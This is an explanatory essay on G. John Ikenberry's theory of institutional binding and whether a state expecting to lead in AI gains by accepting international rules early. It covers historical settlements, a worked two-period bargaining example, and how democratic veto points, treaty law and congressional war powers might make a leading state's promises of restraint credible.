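# Institutional binding and whether a rising AI leader gains by accepting rules early

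## What institutional binding means and why it is asked of AI

Institutional binding is a strategy in international politics in which states that might threaten one another join common institutions, such as a standing alliance or a trade body, whose rules limit how each may use its power. The strongest state also joins and accepts these limits. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry develops the idea most fully in *After Victory* (2000). He argues that a state at the height of its power can gain by accepting limits, because weaker states will then consent to an order that preserves its position.

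The argument now bears on artificial intelligence because one state may come to lead in AI by a wide margin, and it is an open question whether that state would benefit from accepting rules before it does. Ikenberry wrote about what the winners of great wars do next, not about AI, and the argument is easiest to follow in that setting.

### A windfall of power

Ikenberry starts from years like 1815, 1919 and 1945, when a war had destroyed the old arrangements among states and left one state far stronger relative to the rest than before. He calls this new strength a "windfall", and the winner has to decide what to do with it. It can dominate, using its strength to prevail in every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states and go home. Or it can try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that other states accept.

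Ikenberry is mostly interested in the attempt to build an order, which is difficult because weaker states have good reason to fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them whatever it promises. To give them grounds to believe otherwise, the leader offers strategic restraint, limiting its use of power now in return for their lasting cooperation. Whether the exchange benefits the leader depends on how much freedom of action it gives up and how much it values the others' cooperation.

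In this literature, an order is the set of basic rules and arrangements by which states deal with one another. Ikenberry defines institutions broadly, to include formal and informal organisations, rules, routines and practices. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, lists human rights and free trade as institutions in this sense, alongside the United Nations and the World Court.

As *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) describes it, binding works roughly by having a state invite a possible rival into a joint alliance or association, rather than look for allies against it as it ordinarily would. Each side then sees more of what the other is planning and has a channel for influencing it. This makes surprises rarer and reduces the worst-case planning that drives arms races. The institution also sets out what its members have agreed to do and makes it harder for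 them to do anything else. A leader that binds itself in this way gives up some discretion in exchange for cooperation it does not have to coerce.

Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, distinguish the asymmetrical binding typical of empires and hegemonies (a hegemon is a leader whose lead is large and general) from the "co-binding" they find among liberal states, where each member constrains the others and itself. In practice a leader will want to bind others tightly and itself loosely. Ikenberry concedes that the United States after 1945 tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as it could. He claims only that the institutions inevitably put some limits on American power too.

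Lock-in means that rules persist because leaving or replacing them is harder than keeping them. A leader has an interest in lock-in because rules it shapes at the peak of its strength may continue to favour it after it declines.

The remaining term, returns to power, means what a state gains from being stronger. It is the least familiar of the terms and probably the most important. Where no institutions restrain states, the returns are high because the stronger state wins its disputes and can use the winnings to become stronger still. Binding institutions should lower these returns. Roland quotes Ikenberry's general rule that stable political orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

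Ikenberry compares institutional binding to a domestic constitution. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it cannot cancel the next election or outlaw the opposition. The losers know that their losses are limited and temporary, so they have a reason to keep taking part instead of fighting over the result. In his usage, an order among states has "constitutional" characteristics to the degree that its institutions similarly stop a state from turning a momentary advantage into a permanent one. He had already made the comparison in *Constitutional Politics in International Relations* (1998), which describes constitutions as compromises in which a leading state agrees to limit its power.

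The analogy has a weakness that matters a good deal for AI. A domestic constitution has courts and police behind it, and normally an army that obeys whoever won lawfully, but no such authority stands above the strongest state in the world. Ikenberry answers that the contrast between orderly domestic politics and lawless international politics is overdrawn, since politics inside some countries is ruthless and some areas of international politics run on consent. That is true, but it doesn't explain who would stop a leader that decided to ignore the rules. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019). By then, the Iraq War and the first Trump administration had given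 doubters more evidence.

### Rival accounts of order, and the forerunners

Ikenberry argued against two schools and amended a third. Balance-of-power theorists, of whom Kenneth Waltz is the best known, argue that because no government stands above states to protect them, a condition they call anarchy, weaker states will band together against the strongest. They expect alliances to be temporary, weakening once the threat that produced them has gone.

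Robert Gilpin argues that a hegemon creates international order and uses rewards and threats to keep other states in it, so the rules reflect the distribution of power at the time. When that distribution shifts far enough, conflict and eventually a great war follow, and the newly dominant state then sets new terms.

Robert Keohane argues that institutions help states cooperate by supplying information, making agreements easier to reach and reducing the incentive to cheat. Keohane and Martin (1995) assume that states are self-interested and that no higher authority enforces their agreements, and they expect cooperation only where states share significant interests.

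Ikenberry agrees with Gilpin that leaders build orders and with Keohane that institutions serve the interests of the states that create them. But he thinks a leader's restraint explains some of what Gilpin attributes to its strength. He differs from Keohane mainly over timing and purpose. Keohane's best-known book is about how institutions keep cooperation going after a hegemon has declined. Ikenberry thinks they matter just as much when hegemony begins, as a means of political control over other states and partly over the leader itself.

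These are pure types, and no historical order matches any of them exactly. The survey *Alliances and Treaties*, which sorts European orders into anarchic, hegemonic and constitutional, finds that relations between European states combined features of all three. Ikenberry likewise calls his model an ideal type to which no settlement fully conforms. It is therefore more useful to ask how far institutions restrained the leader of a given order, since a yes or no will rarely be accurate.

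The practice of binding is much older than the theory, and Ikenberry credits three scholars who described it before he did. One is the historian Paul Schroeder. His essay *Alliances, 1815–1945* (Schroeder 2004), first published in 1976, begins by noting that lawyers had long defined an alliance as a treaty that commits states to aid each other with armed force in stated circumstances. The essay's subtitle describes alliances as "weapons of power and tools of management". Ikenberry took from it the idea of management, that a state may sign an alliance to keep some control over its ally.

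Joseph Grieco, writing in the 1990s about the Maastricht Treaty on European union, argued that a weaker state may want common rules with a strong neighbour because the rules give it a say in what the neighbour does. He called this "voice opportunities", after the economist Albert Hirschman's contrast between leaving an organisation and speaking up inside it. Daniel Deudney analysed the United States before its Civil War as a system of republics that had bound themselves together without becoming an ordinary centralised state. He and Ikenberry later applied the idea to the Western alliance.

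Schroeder describes states that bind an ally to control it, and Grieco describes weaker states that do so to be heard. Neither motive explains why the most powerful state would accept limits that nobody could force on it, which is the question Ikenberry took up.

### The settlements of 1815 and 1919

The victors of 1648 and 1713 had sought safety mainly by separating the great powers and balancing them against one another. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, which left Britain the leading power, the great powers took a new approach and set out to manage Europe's affairs jointly, in what historians call the Concert of Europe. McMillan (2007) describes one family of its practices as "grouping", in which the powers restrained a state by keeping it close. A proposed general guarantee of security came to nothing. Ikenberry attributes the failure chiefly to the undemocratic character of the states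 involved, which could not make reliably binding promises. His main example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, points out that the century's wars were relatively few and limited, but it would be rash to credit much of that to binding, since Ikenberry finds only traces of constitutional order in the settlement.

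In 1919 the conditions looked better. The leading Western powers were democracies, and the American president, Woodrow Wilson, proposed a far more ambitious institution, the League of Nations. British and French leaders worried about both American domination and American abandonment, and they tried to get a firm American promise to defend them. Wilson stopped short of that traditional commitment, expecting the spread of democracy to make the League work without it. The US Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty, and the United States never joined. Ikenberry believes that a bargain was within reach, and he blames the failure on Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities, together with the allies' conflicting interests. He may be right, but the explanation is convenient, because 1919 would otherwise count against his theory, which predicts that democracies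 can manage this sort of bargain. His stronger point is that the American lead was much smaller than it would be in 1945, the settlement he regards as the clearest case of binding.

### What changes with AI

A great war wipes out the old rules and leaves exhausted states that need the winner's help. AI has had no comparable war or postwar settlement. Existing treaties, alliances and trade rules are still in place, and states have not lost anything yet. A would-be AI leader therefore has less room to set new rules and fewer partners who badly need what it can offer.

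The AI lead is also only anticipated, whereas Ikenberry's victors had already won theirs. A victor offers to restrain power that everyone can see. A state that merely expects to lead in AI would be offering to restrain power that it does not have and may never get, so its promise is easier to give and probably less valuable to receive. Expectations also change the timing. Ikenberry remarks that weaker states which expect a hegemon to decline might do better to wait for a more favourable deal. If everyone instead expects the leader's power to grow soon, the leader has a reason to delay the bargain and the weaker states have a reason to hurry. These include middle powers such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have some resources and diplomatic weight but no prospect of leading at the AI frontier alone.

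In 1945 the American government commanded the armed forces that made the United States the leader, whereas private companies build and run many of the most capable AI systems. A government that signed an agreement on AI would have to make its own companies comply, so "the leading state" is partly shorthand for a government and several firms whose interests may differ.

The hardest case is a decisive capability gap, an AI lead large enough for its holder to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. Writers on AI usually call this a decisive strategic advantage. Having the best systems is not enough, and neither is a lead that rivals close before it has decided any outcome. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons would not have qualified, since it did not get the United States what it wanted in Eastern Europe and it ended with the Soviet test of 1949. Nobody knows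 whether AI will ever produce such a gap.

If AI gave one state a decisive lead, Ikenberry's reasoning might no longer apply. He argues that a bigger disparity of power makes an institutional bargain more likely, because the leader has more to trade and the weaker states have more to fear. That seems plausible for past leads, all of which left the leader wanting something from the other states. A state with a decisive lead could get what it wanted without their consent, so it would gain little from the bargain.

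Applying the theory to AI raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Would a state that expects to lead want rules at all, and would the rules hold once its lead became decisive? A state might sign readily while it was still unsure of winning, then walk away after it had won. Rules that no leader could easily escape might also fail, because no prospective leader would sign them. Whether a state wants rules depends on what it believes beforehand, above all how confident it is of winning and how much it will need from others if it does. Whether the rules last depends on the exit cost, meaning everything the state would lose by leaving or disabling the institution, from reputation to market access, and on whether the other members would still be strong enough to impose it.

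## When giving up freedom of action pays the leader

A leader that joins binding institutions keeps its army, money and technology, but gives up some of its freedom to use them in disputes it could win. The argument over trade after the Second World War gives some idea of how much a leader gives up. The US State Department wanted open markets, while Britain and the continental governments feared a depression and wanted more protection for their weak economies. Ikenberry notes that Washington used its money as leverage, most openly in 1946, when it offered Britain a loan on condition that holders of sterling could exchange it for other currencies. That arrangement failed. But Washington preferred an agreement to a deadlock, and accepted terms far from its original proposals. It could probably have got better terms by pressing each government separately, and the difference between those terms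 and the ones it accepted is roughly what it gave up through restraint.

### What the leader gets in return

The most immediate benefit of accepting rules is cooperation that the leader doesn't have to force. A state that rules by threats has to watch the others, bargain with them one at a time and occasionally carry out a threat, which uses up part of what it wins. If the others find the rules tolerable, they will mostly comply without all this effort. That saving matters a good deal to the argument, because if coercion took no effort, the strongest state would have much less reason to bargain over rules.

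Consent should also make other states less keen to band together against the leader. Ikenberry sorts hegemonic orders by what holds them together. In the harshest kind, weaker states would overturn the order if they were strong enough. In a milder kind, the leader provides something useful, such as a market or protection from a neighbour, and the benefit outweighs the danger of depending on the leader. In the mildest kind, institutions also restrain the leader. Weaker states could still form a coalition against such a leader, but they would gain less by doing so because they have less to fear from it.

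Waltz still expects weaker states to band together against the strongest. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the enemy that had held the Western alliances together and left the United States without an equal, yet the alliances lasted. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argued that they lasted because binding institutions and American restraint had made American power less alarming. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued more simply that the United States was too far ahead for any coalition to match. Both explanations predict that other states will not band together against the leader while the gap is large, so the fact that they did not do so in the 1990s is weak evidence for either.

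Ikenberry's argument relies heavily on lock-in, which is valuable mainly to a leader that expects to decline. A leader that expects its power to keep growing gains little from lock-in and may even lose, because the rules would hold it to terms it accepted when it was weaker.

### What the others get

When a leader gives up some freedom of action, weaker states worry somewhat less about being dominated or abandoned. Ikenberry's boldest example of reduced fear of domination is the Soviet Union, which was outside the Western order. He argues that Soviet leaders acquiesced in a united Germany within NATO because Western institutions made it less likely that Western states would exploit Soviet weakness. The institutions may have helped, but the Soviet Union also had few good alternatives by then, so it is hard to say how much of its acquiescence came from reassurance.

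The evidence about abandonment is more direct. In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, announced aid for Europe. The British diplomat Oliver Franks later recalled that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, saw the value of the money but was struck first by the fact that the Americans were not going to withdraw as they had after the First World War. Ikenberry thinks that many governments worried more about losing the United States than about being dominated by it, partly because it was an ocean away. The historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation".

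Governments want the leader to promise restraint if they fear domination, and to promise to keep supporting them if they fear abandonment. A standing alliance can provide both promises, since it commits the leader to defend its partners and gives them regular occasions to argue with it. Rules that only forbid things would not reassure a state that mainly worries the leader will stop helping.

### Bigger leads, and the case for waiting

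Ikenberry claims that a bigger gap in power makes a settlement more likely, partly because of what the leader can trade and what the others fear, and partly because a leader that is far ahead can more easily give up gains today for later ones. Of the three settlements he compares, the one in 1945 followed the largest lead and relied most heavily on institutions.

Three settlements are a small sample for a general rule, and they differ in more than the size of the lead. Most of the powers of 1815 were not democracies, and the Western states after 1945 soon faced the Soviet Union. Ikenberry grants that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions achieved by themselves, so he relies heavily on what happened after it ended.

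When Ikenberry explains why a bigger gap helps, he describes why weaker states would want a deal, but for the leader he mostly describes the ability to make one. A leader that can make a deal may still not want to, and a bigger lead may well make it less willing, because it needs less from the others. After 1945 the United States was at least as dominant in East Asia as in Western Europe. Yet it joined a common alliance in Europe, while in East Asia it mostly signed separate security pacts that left it freer to act. A plausible reason is that it wanted more from the Europeans. If so, the size of the lead mattered less than what the leader still needed.

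Ikenberry asks why weaker states that expect the hegemon to decline don't wait for a better deal. Waiting is dangerous because the leader is strongest and least restrained during those years. The weaker states may also be wrong about the decline. At the end of the Cold War many observers expected the American lead to shrink, but by Ikenberry's figures the American economy grew by 26 per cent between 1990 and 1998, against 17 per cent for Europe and 7 per cent for Japan. A government that had held out for a weaker America would have ended the decade in a weaker position itself. A leader can also make waiting less attractive through strategic restraint, by offering better terms than its strength would let it demand.

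All of this assumes a leader at or near the height of its power. The same bargain works differently for a leader whose power is still growing, as some simple arithmetic helps show.

### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Ikenberry or his critics. A leader and a single party called "the others" divide a gain worth 1 in each of two periods. Both value a gain in the second period at 0.9 times the same gain in the first, since most people value later gains a little less.

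Without rules, the leader takes a share equal to its power and the others get the rest, but the leader spends 0.05 in each period on enforcement. With rules, nobody spends anything on enforcement, and the leader gets a fixed share, s, in both periods. Because the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, the fixed share is worth 1.9 × s to the leader and leaves 1.9 × (1 − s) for the others.

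A leader at its peak might have a power share of 0.8 now and 0.5 later. Without rules, it loses 0.05 to enforcement in each period, so it gets 0.75 now and 0.45 later. With the later period weighted at 0.9, this is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 1.155, so the leader will accept any fixed share above 1.155 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.61. Without rules, the others would get 0.2 now and 0.5 later, worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. They need a fixed share of at least 0.65 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.34, which leaves the leader at most about 0.66. The two sides can therefore agree on any leader's share s between about 0.61 and 0.66.

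A rising leader might have a power share of 0.6 now and 0.9 later. Without rules it gets 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.315, so it needs a fixed share s of at least 1.315 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.69. The others would get 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.49 without rules, so they need at least 0.49 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.26, which leaves the leader at most about 0.74. The two sides can therefore agree on any s between about 0.69 and 0.74.

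In both cases the range of possible agreements is 0.05 wide, equal to the enforcement cost that the rules save. A bigger lead moves this range upwards without widening it. Ikenberry's claim about disparity therefore needs a further assumption, such as that coercion becomes more costly as the gap grows, or that weaker states fear a very small share more than its size alone would suggest.

The example offers an answer to the puzzle about waiting. Suppose that at the leader's peak, the two sides settle on the midpoint, which gives the leader about 0.63. The others get 0.37 immediately instead of 0.2, but give up 0.13 in the second period. They would reject that share only if they valued the second period more than about 1.26 times as much as the first. They might do so if they expected the leader to decline quickly and stay down for a long time.

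### Which side wants to leave

Suppose the rising leader also settles at the midpoint of its range, about 0.72. In the second period, each party can compare what it gets under the rules with what it would get without them.

| Second period | Under the rules | Without rules | Would rather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader past its peak | 0.63 | 0.45 | stay |
| The others, facing that leader | 0.37 | 0.50 | leave |
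| Leader that has risen | 0.72 | 0.85 | leave |
| The others, facing that leader | 0.28 | 0.10 | stay |

Once a leader is past its peak, it benefits from the rules, while the others would be better off without them. Early rules must therefore bind the others if the leader is to benefit. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind itself only loosely after 1945, which fits this argument because a leader that expects to decline mainly needs its partners to stay.

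Once the leader has risen, the others want to keep the rules and the leader wants to drop them. It gains 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13 by leaving, so early rules hold only if leaving also causes it losses of more than about 0.13. These might include lost reputation or markets. The threshold depends on how far power shifts. If the leader rose from 0.6 to only 0.7, the same calculation would give about 0.03.

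The order of losses and gains explains the difference. A leader at its peak takes the loss first, accepting 0.63 when it could have had 0.75. It gains in the second period, when the rules give it 0.63 and its own strength would bring only 0.45. It might still be tempted to cheat in the first period, for a gain of about 0.12. But if cheating made the others abandon the rules, it would lose a later benefit that it values at about 0.16 at that point. Self-interest therefore keeps it to the rules, provided it trusts the others to stay in afterwards.

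A rising leader benefits from the rules before they restrain it. It gets 0.72 in a period when its own strength would have brought 0.55, and has to show restraint only later, when it is stronger and has nothing further to gain from them. Its position is then a bit like that of a borrower who has grown more powerful than the bank. The rules also keep returns to power low, so the leader's share doesn't grow with its strength. This reassures the others, but the leader will come to resent it.

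If everyone expects one side to break the deal, the deal probably won't happen. If the others knew that the rising leader would leave in the second period without penalty, they would refuse to sign, because they would get 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.37 by signing and 0.49 by refusing. A leader at its peak would likewise refuse if it knew that the others would leave, since it would get 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 1.04, by signing and 1.155 without rules. The political scientist Robert Powell has shown that this problem can cause wars, when a declining state fights now because it cannot trust a rising one to honour a bargain later.

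Schweller's doubt about whether institutions effectively limit a hegemon therefore matters much more when the leader is rising. A leader at its peak has a future benefit to protect, so the rules can work even if they constrain it only weakly. A bargain with a rising leader depends entirely on whether that leader's commitment is credible, and it is the party that will be hardest to constrain. A state that expects to lead in AI but does not yet lead by a wide margin is a rising leader in this sense. Ikenberry's main case, the United States in 1945, is much closer to a leader at its peak.

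The rising leader, too, gains only a little by signing early. If it waited until the second period, the two sides could agree on a share for it between 0.85, which it could take for itself, and 0.90, which would leave the others no better off. At the midpoint, its total would be 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.875, or about 1.34, compared with about 1.36 from signing early.

A rising leader might eventually expect to decline. It would then be at its peak and again have a reason to want lasting rules. The example covers only two periods, so it leaves this out. How much this prospect would reassure the others would depend on how long the leader expected to stay on top.

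### What the example leaves out

With these numbers, keeping the share fixed has no value in itself. A deal that gave the rising leader 0.60 in the first period and 0.85 in the second would be worth the same to both sides as a steady 0.72, and the leader would have no reason to leave. The others might still hate it, because their second-period share of 0.15 could leave them unable to defend themselves or refuse a demand. In this arithmetic, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is no worse than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Weaker states surely disagree, and in Ikenberry's account their fear of the worst outcomes is a large part of why they want binding institutions.

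The example also assumes that everyone knows how power will shift. Suppose instead that a state with 0.6 of the power has an even chance of rising to 0.9 or slipping to 0.5. The two sides would bargain on the basis of its average second-period power, 0.7, and the midpoint would be about 0.62. A cautious state might like this deal as insurance, because it would keep 0.62 even if its power fell to 0.5. But the uncertainty would also make leaving more tempting if the state did reach 0.9. It would then gain about 0.23 by leaving, compared with 0.13 when everyone had foreseen the rise.

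Cooperation may increase the total as well as save on enforcement. If the rules made the second period's total about 19 per cent larger, a share of 0.72 would be worth as much to the risen leader as the 0.85 it could get by leaving, so no exit cost would be needed to keep it in. A smaller increase would still lower the exit cost required. This is probably the most hopeful of the omissions, but it helps only if the leader would lose most of the extra gains by leaving.

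Treating the other governments as one party is the most generous assumption. A leader can offer some of them a favourable deal and ignore objections from the rest. Each government might also prefer to let others punish a leader that leaves. An exit cost of 0.13 that depends on twenty governments acting together may be much smaller when the leader actually leaves.

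## Democratic openness and veto points as grounds for trust

A bargain with a rising leader holds only if the leader keeps it after growing stronger, and Ikenberry thinks the leader's domestic politics can give other states some assurance that it will. He argues that institutions are harder to undo between democracies than between other states, so democracies can use them more readily to reassure weaker partners. He reasons that foreign governments can see a democracy making policy and can lobby inside it, and that several bodies must usually agree before it breaks a promise.

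### How an open political system might reassure others

When a democracy makes policy in the open, a foreign government can read the budget, follow the hearings and judge from the arguments inside the capital how much support a promise has. The political scientist James Fearon gave a further reason to take public statements seriously. In a 1994 article on international crises, he argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down will be punished at home, a penalty political scientists call audience costs. A government that is bluffing can drop a private threat without this penalty, so one that makes its threat in public is more likely to mean it. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage because elected leaders cannot stop voters from punishing them.

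Lobbying lets weaker states try to change a policy before it hurts them. Their embassies brief members of Congress, and they can work with American companies that want the same thing. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Governments outside the top tier objected, and so did the chipmaker Nvidia. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before most of its requirements took effect. Those governments got what they wanted, though Nvidia's objections and the new administration's own views probably mattered more. Lobbying is most useful to a foreign state with a powerful domestic ally.

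The political scientist George Tsebelis gives the most precise account of the third feature. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows, but its stability also depends on how far apart their preferences are.

In a hypothetical example, a scale from 0 to 10 measures how freely a government may use AI against other states, with 10 meaning complete freedom. The law sets the limit at 5, while the president wants 8, the House of Representatives 7 and the Senate 4. The Senate will block any loosening, and the other two will block any tightening, so the limit stays at 5. If an election moves the Senate's preference to 6, all three will prefer 6 to 5 and can loosen the limit, although there are still three veto players.

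Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argued against the common view that legislatures mostly hinder international cooperation. Many agreements need money or new laws, and a legislature that took part in making the promise is more likely to provide them. A president who goes around Congress may get a deal sooner, but the foreign partner has less reason to trust that it will be kept. Some of Martin's evidence came from the European Union, where countries whose parliaments had a formal say in their government's positions, such as Denmark, tended to be better at putting EU directives into national law.

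### The record on alliances and threats

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that democracies were no more likely to end an alliance before it was due to expire when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one. In nondemocracies, such changes were associated with early endings. These results bear on the concern that frequent changes of leader might make democracies less reliable, since a new leader may not care about an old promise.

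This is probably the best evidence for democratic reliability, and it answers a worry that US allies have at election time. Other research finds the same contrast between democracies and other states in UN General Assembly votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where a new leader with different supporters tends to change policy in both types of state.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, dispute the idea that lasting alliances show that allies are reliable. They argue that democracies gain the most credibility from formal alliances, which states sign to make their promises more believable. A state that tends to break its promises has more reason to sign an alliance, but signing doesn't make it reliable. In wars, they found democracies less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid.

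Both findings could be true, because keeping a treaty is different from fighting for an ally. Veto points may help explain both, since they make it harder to change policy, whether by leaving an alliance or by going to war. They can also delay aid. President Biden asked Congress for a large package of aid to Ukraine in October 2023, and Congress didn't pass it until April 2024. Veto points therefore offer more to states that fear domination by a leading state than to states that fear abandonment, because the checks that can stop it from attacking others can also stop it from helping them.

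IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, shares the common view that democracies honour their alliances more often than other states do. Yet allies seem not to rely on a democracy's promises alone. IGCC notes that Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, even after Biden had promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory.

The American-led coalition in Iraq was an informal commitment, and *Paths towards coalition defection* examines when democracies pulled their troops out of it. A change of leader brought early withdrawal only when the new leader was on the left and faced no upcoming election. Many withdrawals came under the leaders who had sent the troops, so election results would not have helped much in predicting them.

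The economic evidence is mixed too. Kiesow Cortez cites one study that finds democracies more likely to form preferential trade agreements, and another that finds them less likely to comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which restricts controls on currency payments.

The evidence for audience costs is weaker. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind earlier findings that democracies make more effective threats. Those data sets contained few threats of any kind, few successful threats by democracies, and no proper measure of whether a threat had worked. Using a new data set designed for the purpose, they found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states. Case studies of past crises also suggest that authoritarian governments often fail to notice the domestic pressures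 that are supposed to make a democracy's threats believable.

### Promising restraint is different from threatening

The finding on threats counts against audience costs as a general theory, but it has less bearing on promises of restraint. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible, because it can more easily carry them out, but makes its assurances of restraint less credible, because it can more easily ignore them. They tested this in a survey experiment where American citizens read about an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of past restraint made the assurances more credible.

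A survey of ordinary Americans is only indirect evidence of how governments judge each other, but history offers some support. Cebul and colleagues cite research concluding that Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint once American troops had crossed into North Korea in October 1950. They also discuss Muammar Gaddafi, who sought American assurances against regime change before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. American voters and courts did not prevent this, and other governments almost certainly noticed.

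Voters may also have less reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, which may benefit the country, than for backing down from a threat, which may make it look weak. Some research suggests that voters do punish leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, but wars usually bring casualties and higher spending, which voters dislike anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking such a promise if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might have little to complain about if an AI-enabled attack succeeded quickly with few American casualties.

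Foreign governments can also impose audience costs by refusing to trust the leader next time. Patell and Guest point out that this works only if the leader will still need those governments later. They think the loss of reputation would still discourage the leader somewhat from breaking a promise, because ruling over hostile states is less attractive than outgrowing them peacefully, but probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

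Veto points can restrain a leader even if no one wants to punish the leader afterwards. If Congress must approve an attack and refuses, the president can't lawfully launch it. This makes veto points a better basis for restraint than audience costs, provided that both making the promise and deciding to break it have to go through them.

### What has passed through the veto points

American law allows a president to make international commitments in several ways, and they differ greatly in how many people can later object.

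| Form of commitment | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president, unless Congress has legislated otherwise |
| Congressional-executive agreement, such as most trade deals | The president and a majority in both houses | Disputed, though Congress must repeal any laws that carry it out |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president |
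| Voluntary accord | Whoever signs | Whoever signed |

The Obama administration treated the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. American openness had let Iran see in advance how weak the promise was, but it had not made the promise any stronger.

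Most American international agreements since the Second World War have been executive agreements of some kind. A treaty almost always needs Senate votes from both parties, and the Senate has rejected or ignored several that presidents signed. Voluntary accords, such as the White House Accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026, are easier still to make. The United States can therefore make its least reassuring promises much faster than its most reassuring ones.

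Even a treaty offers less protection than the vote needed to approve it suggests. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978, President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan under a clause that let either side leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that he needed legislative consent. A district court agreed, but an appeals court did not.

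In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for a court to step in, because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president. The treaty ended on schedule, and later presidents have left other treaties without asking the Senate, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

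In December 2023, Congress tried to close this gap for NATO. A provision sponsored by Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio in the annual defence law forbids a president to withdraw from the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars the use of federal money for an unapproved withdrawal. A president who ignored this law would be in the kind of open conflict with Congress that Powell found missing in 1979, so a court might be more willing to hear the case, though it could still call the dispute a political question.

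The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty is a discouraging precedent. The treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers then argued that the requirement unconstitutionally restricted the president. The United States left in November.

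The NATO law deals only with formal exit. The alliance's treaty lets each member decide what action it considers necessary when another is attacked, so a president could keep the United States in NATO and do very little for its allies. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. For such a treaty to reassure other states, Congress would need to restrict withdrawal, preferably when the Senate approved the treaty, and the text would have to define forbidden uses precisely enough that no member could evade it.

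### Seeing and stopping the use of AI

Most of these channels run through the government and reach private AI companies only indirectly. A company does not need a vote in Congress to change its rules for what a model may do, and much of what foreign governments would like to know is a trade secret. Congress also has less financial control over AI than it had over earlier strategic technologies. It paid for the Manhattan Project, although only a few of its members knew about the bomb. AI companies can build data centres with private money, so the work could continue even if Congress refused to fund it.

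A company could act as an informal veto point by refusing to let the military use its model in an attack, but the government might then turn to a competitor. Foreign governments also may not see much difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers, who treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American power.

Secrecy becomes a larger problem once the government turns AI into weapons. The Defense Department can protect its most sensitive technology in special access programmes, which it normally reports to Congress. Patell and Guest explain that the Secretary of Defense can waive part of that reporting, so that only the most senior members of the defence and intelligence committees and a few staff receive the information. These people can object in private, but they can't easily hold a public hearing or persuade colleagues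 who don't know the weapon exists. Foreign governments can't see this debate either, so it can't reassure them.

Congress would be a weaker veto point on a decision to attack than the Constitution suggests. It has the power to declare war, but presidents have often claimed authority to use limited force without its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who does so to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the Libyan operation of 2011 approached that limit, the Obama administration argued that the deadline did not apply because the operation did not amount to "hostilities". The first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The second said it did not need congressional approval to strike Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

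These were all conventional operations that took at least hours and were visible to everyone. A decisive AI-enabled attack might be over before the first report was due. Patell and Guest found a similar problem in a 2014 proposal to replace the War Powers Resolution. The proposal covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by software could be shorter and involve no soldiers. A law that required Congress's consent before any first strike would do more, if Congress could pass it and presidents obeyed it.

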